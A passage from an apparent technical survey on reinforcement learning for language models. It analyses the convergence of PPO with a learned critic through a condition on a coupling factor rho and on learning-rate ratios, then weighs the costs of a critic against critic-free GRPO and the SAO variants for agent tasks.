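The convergence guarantees in the previous section assume no errors from a critic. With a critic, the policy learns from the critic's predictions, while each change in the policy alters what the critic should predict. Su, Liu and colleagues (October 2026) analyse this loop in *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping*. They prove bounds on the squared length of the policy's true gradient and on the squared distance between the critic's weights and the best weights for the current policy, both averaged over training.

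Their central condition is that a number ρ, which measures how strongly the two kinds of error feed each other, stays below 1. If later rewards are not discounted, it has the form

ρ = constant × (policy's learning rate/critic's learning rate)² × (1 − w)²

where w is the weight of the actual reward at the first token. Every error in the bounds is multiplied by 1/(1 − ρ), so ρ = 0.9 makes them ten times as large. Doubling the critic's learning rate lowers ρ to 0.225, and the factor falls to 1.3. Relying less on the critic helps too, since going from α = 0.1 to α = 1.5 divides ρ by about 4. With λ = 1, w is 1 and ρ is zero.

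SAO follows the same logic, setting the critic's learning rate to five times the policy's and updating the critic twice per policy update. But the constant in ρ is unknown for a language model, so nobody can check whether such a run meets the condition. Su and colleagues also stress that the condition is sufficient but not necessary, so training may work well even when it isn't met.

The critic must also be able to represent the true values of every policy that training passes through. Near the best weights, its squared error must be convex and rise at least quadratically with distance from them, and the best weights must change smoothly as the policy changes. The policy must give every relevant action a probability above some fixed minimum and stay within a KL limit while it reuses a batch. A neural critic's error is not guaranteed to be convex in this way, and language models give many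 tokens a probability close to zero. The flat forecasts that Li, Yan and colleagues observed within answers also show how far a real critic can be from the true values.

If the learning rates and the KL limit shrink at the right speed and the batches grow, both averages fall in proportion to T^(−2/5) after T updates. Halving them takes 5.7 times as many updates and at least 11 times as many attempts. The guarantee for the policy bounds only its gradient, which can also be small when the policy is bad, as in the toy policy when the correct answer is very rare. Huang and colleagues' results for methods without a critic bound the shortfall in reward, which is a stronger kind of guarantee, but their assumptions differ, so the rates can't be compared directly.

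### The case for leaving the critic out

The extra memory a critic needs is a serious problem for a model as large as GLM-5.2, which has about 750 billion parameters. A critic also adds settings that can be chosen badly. Wei and colleagues had to choose its learning rate, the number of passes over each batch, α and a pretraining schedule, none of which GRPO has. In Hou and colleagues' tests, training all the critic's layers instead of freezing the attention layers lowered SAO's score by nearly 7 points on AIME 2025, though by only 0.3 on BeyondAIME. A group mean needs no training, so it is as good a baseline on the first step as on the last, and more samples can remove all of its prediction error.

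These advantages matter most when answers are short and take little compute to generate, since a trainer can then use large batches. They matter less for agents, whose attempts take more compute. In the terminal runs, generating the attempts took about 80% of GRPO's estimated GPU-hours, even before counting the computers on which the agents worked. *Dual-Loop Agent Specialization* (2026) adopts SAO's single attempts because each attempt at its programming tasks is a long session in its own software container. The paper presents this choice as a reasonable trade-off for long tasks, and explicitly not as evidence that SAO's estimator beats GRPO in general.

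Starting with an untrained critic can remove the advantage even there. In *Li²SAO* (2026), researchers reproduced SAO without its large-scale critic pretraining, which they could not access. This version lagged behind GRPO early in training, on both single-turn reasoning and agent tasks. Once the critic had learned to predict rewards, it could assign credit along long sequences of tool calls, but it added little in single-turn reasoning. The researchers therefore compare attempts in groups while the critic learns, and switch to single attempts once its predictions are accurate enough.
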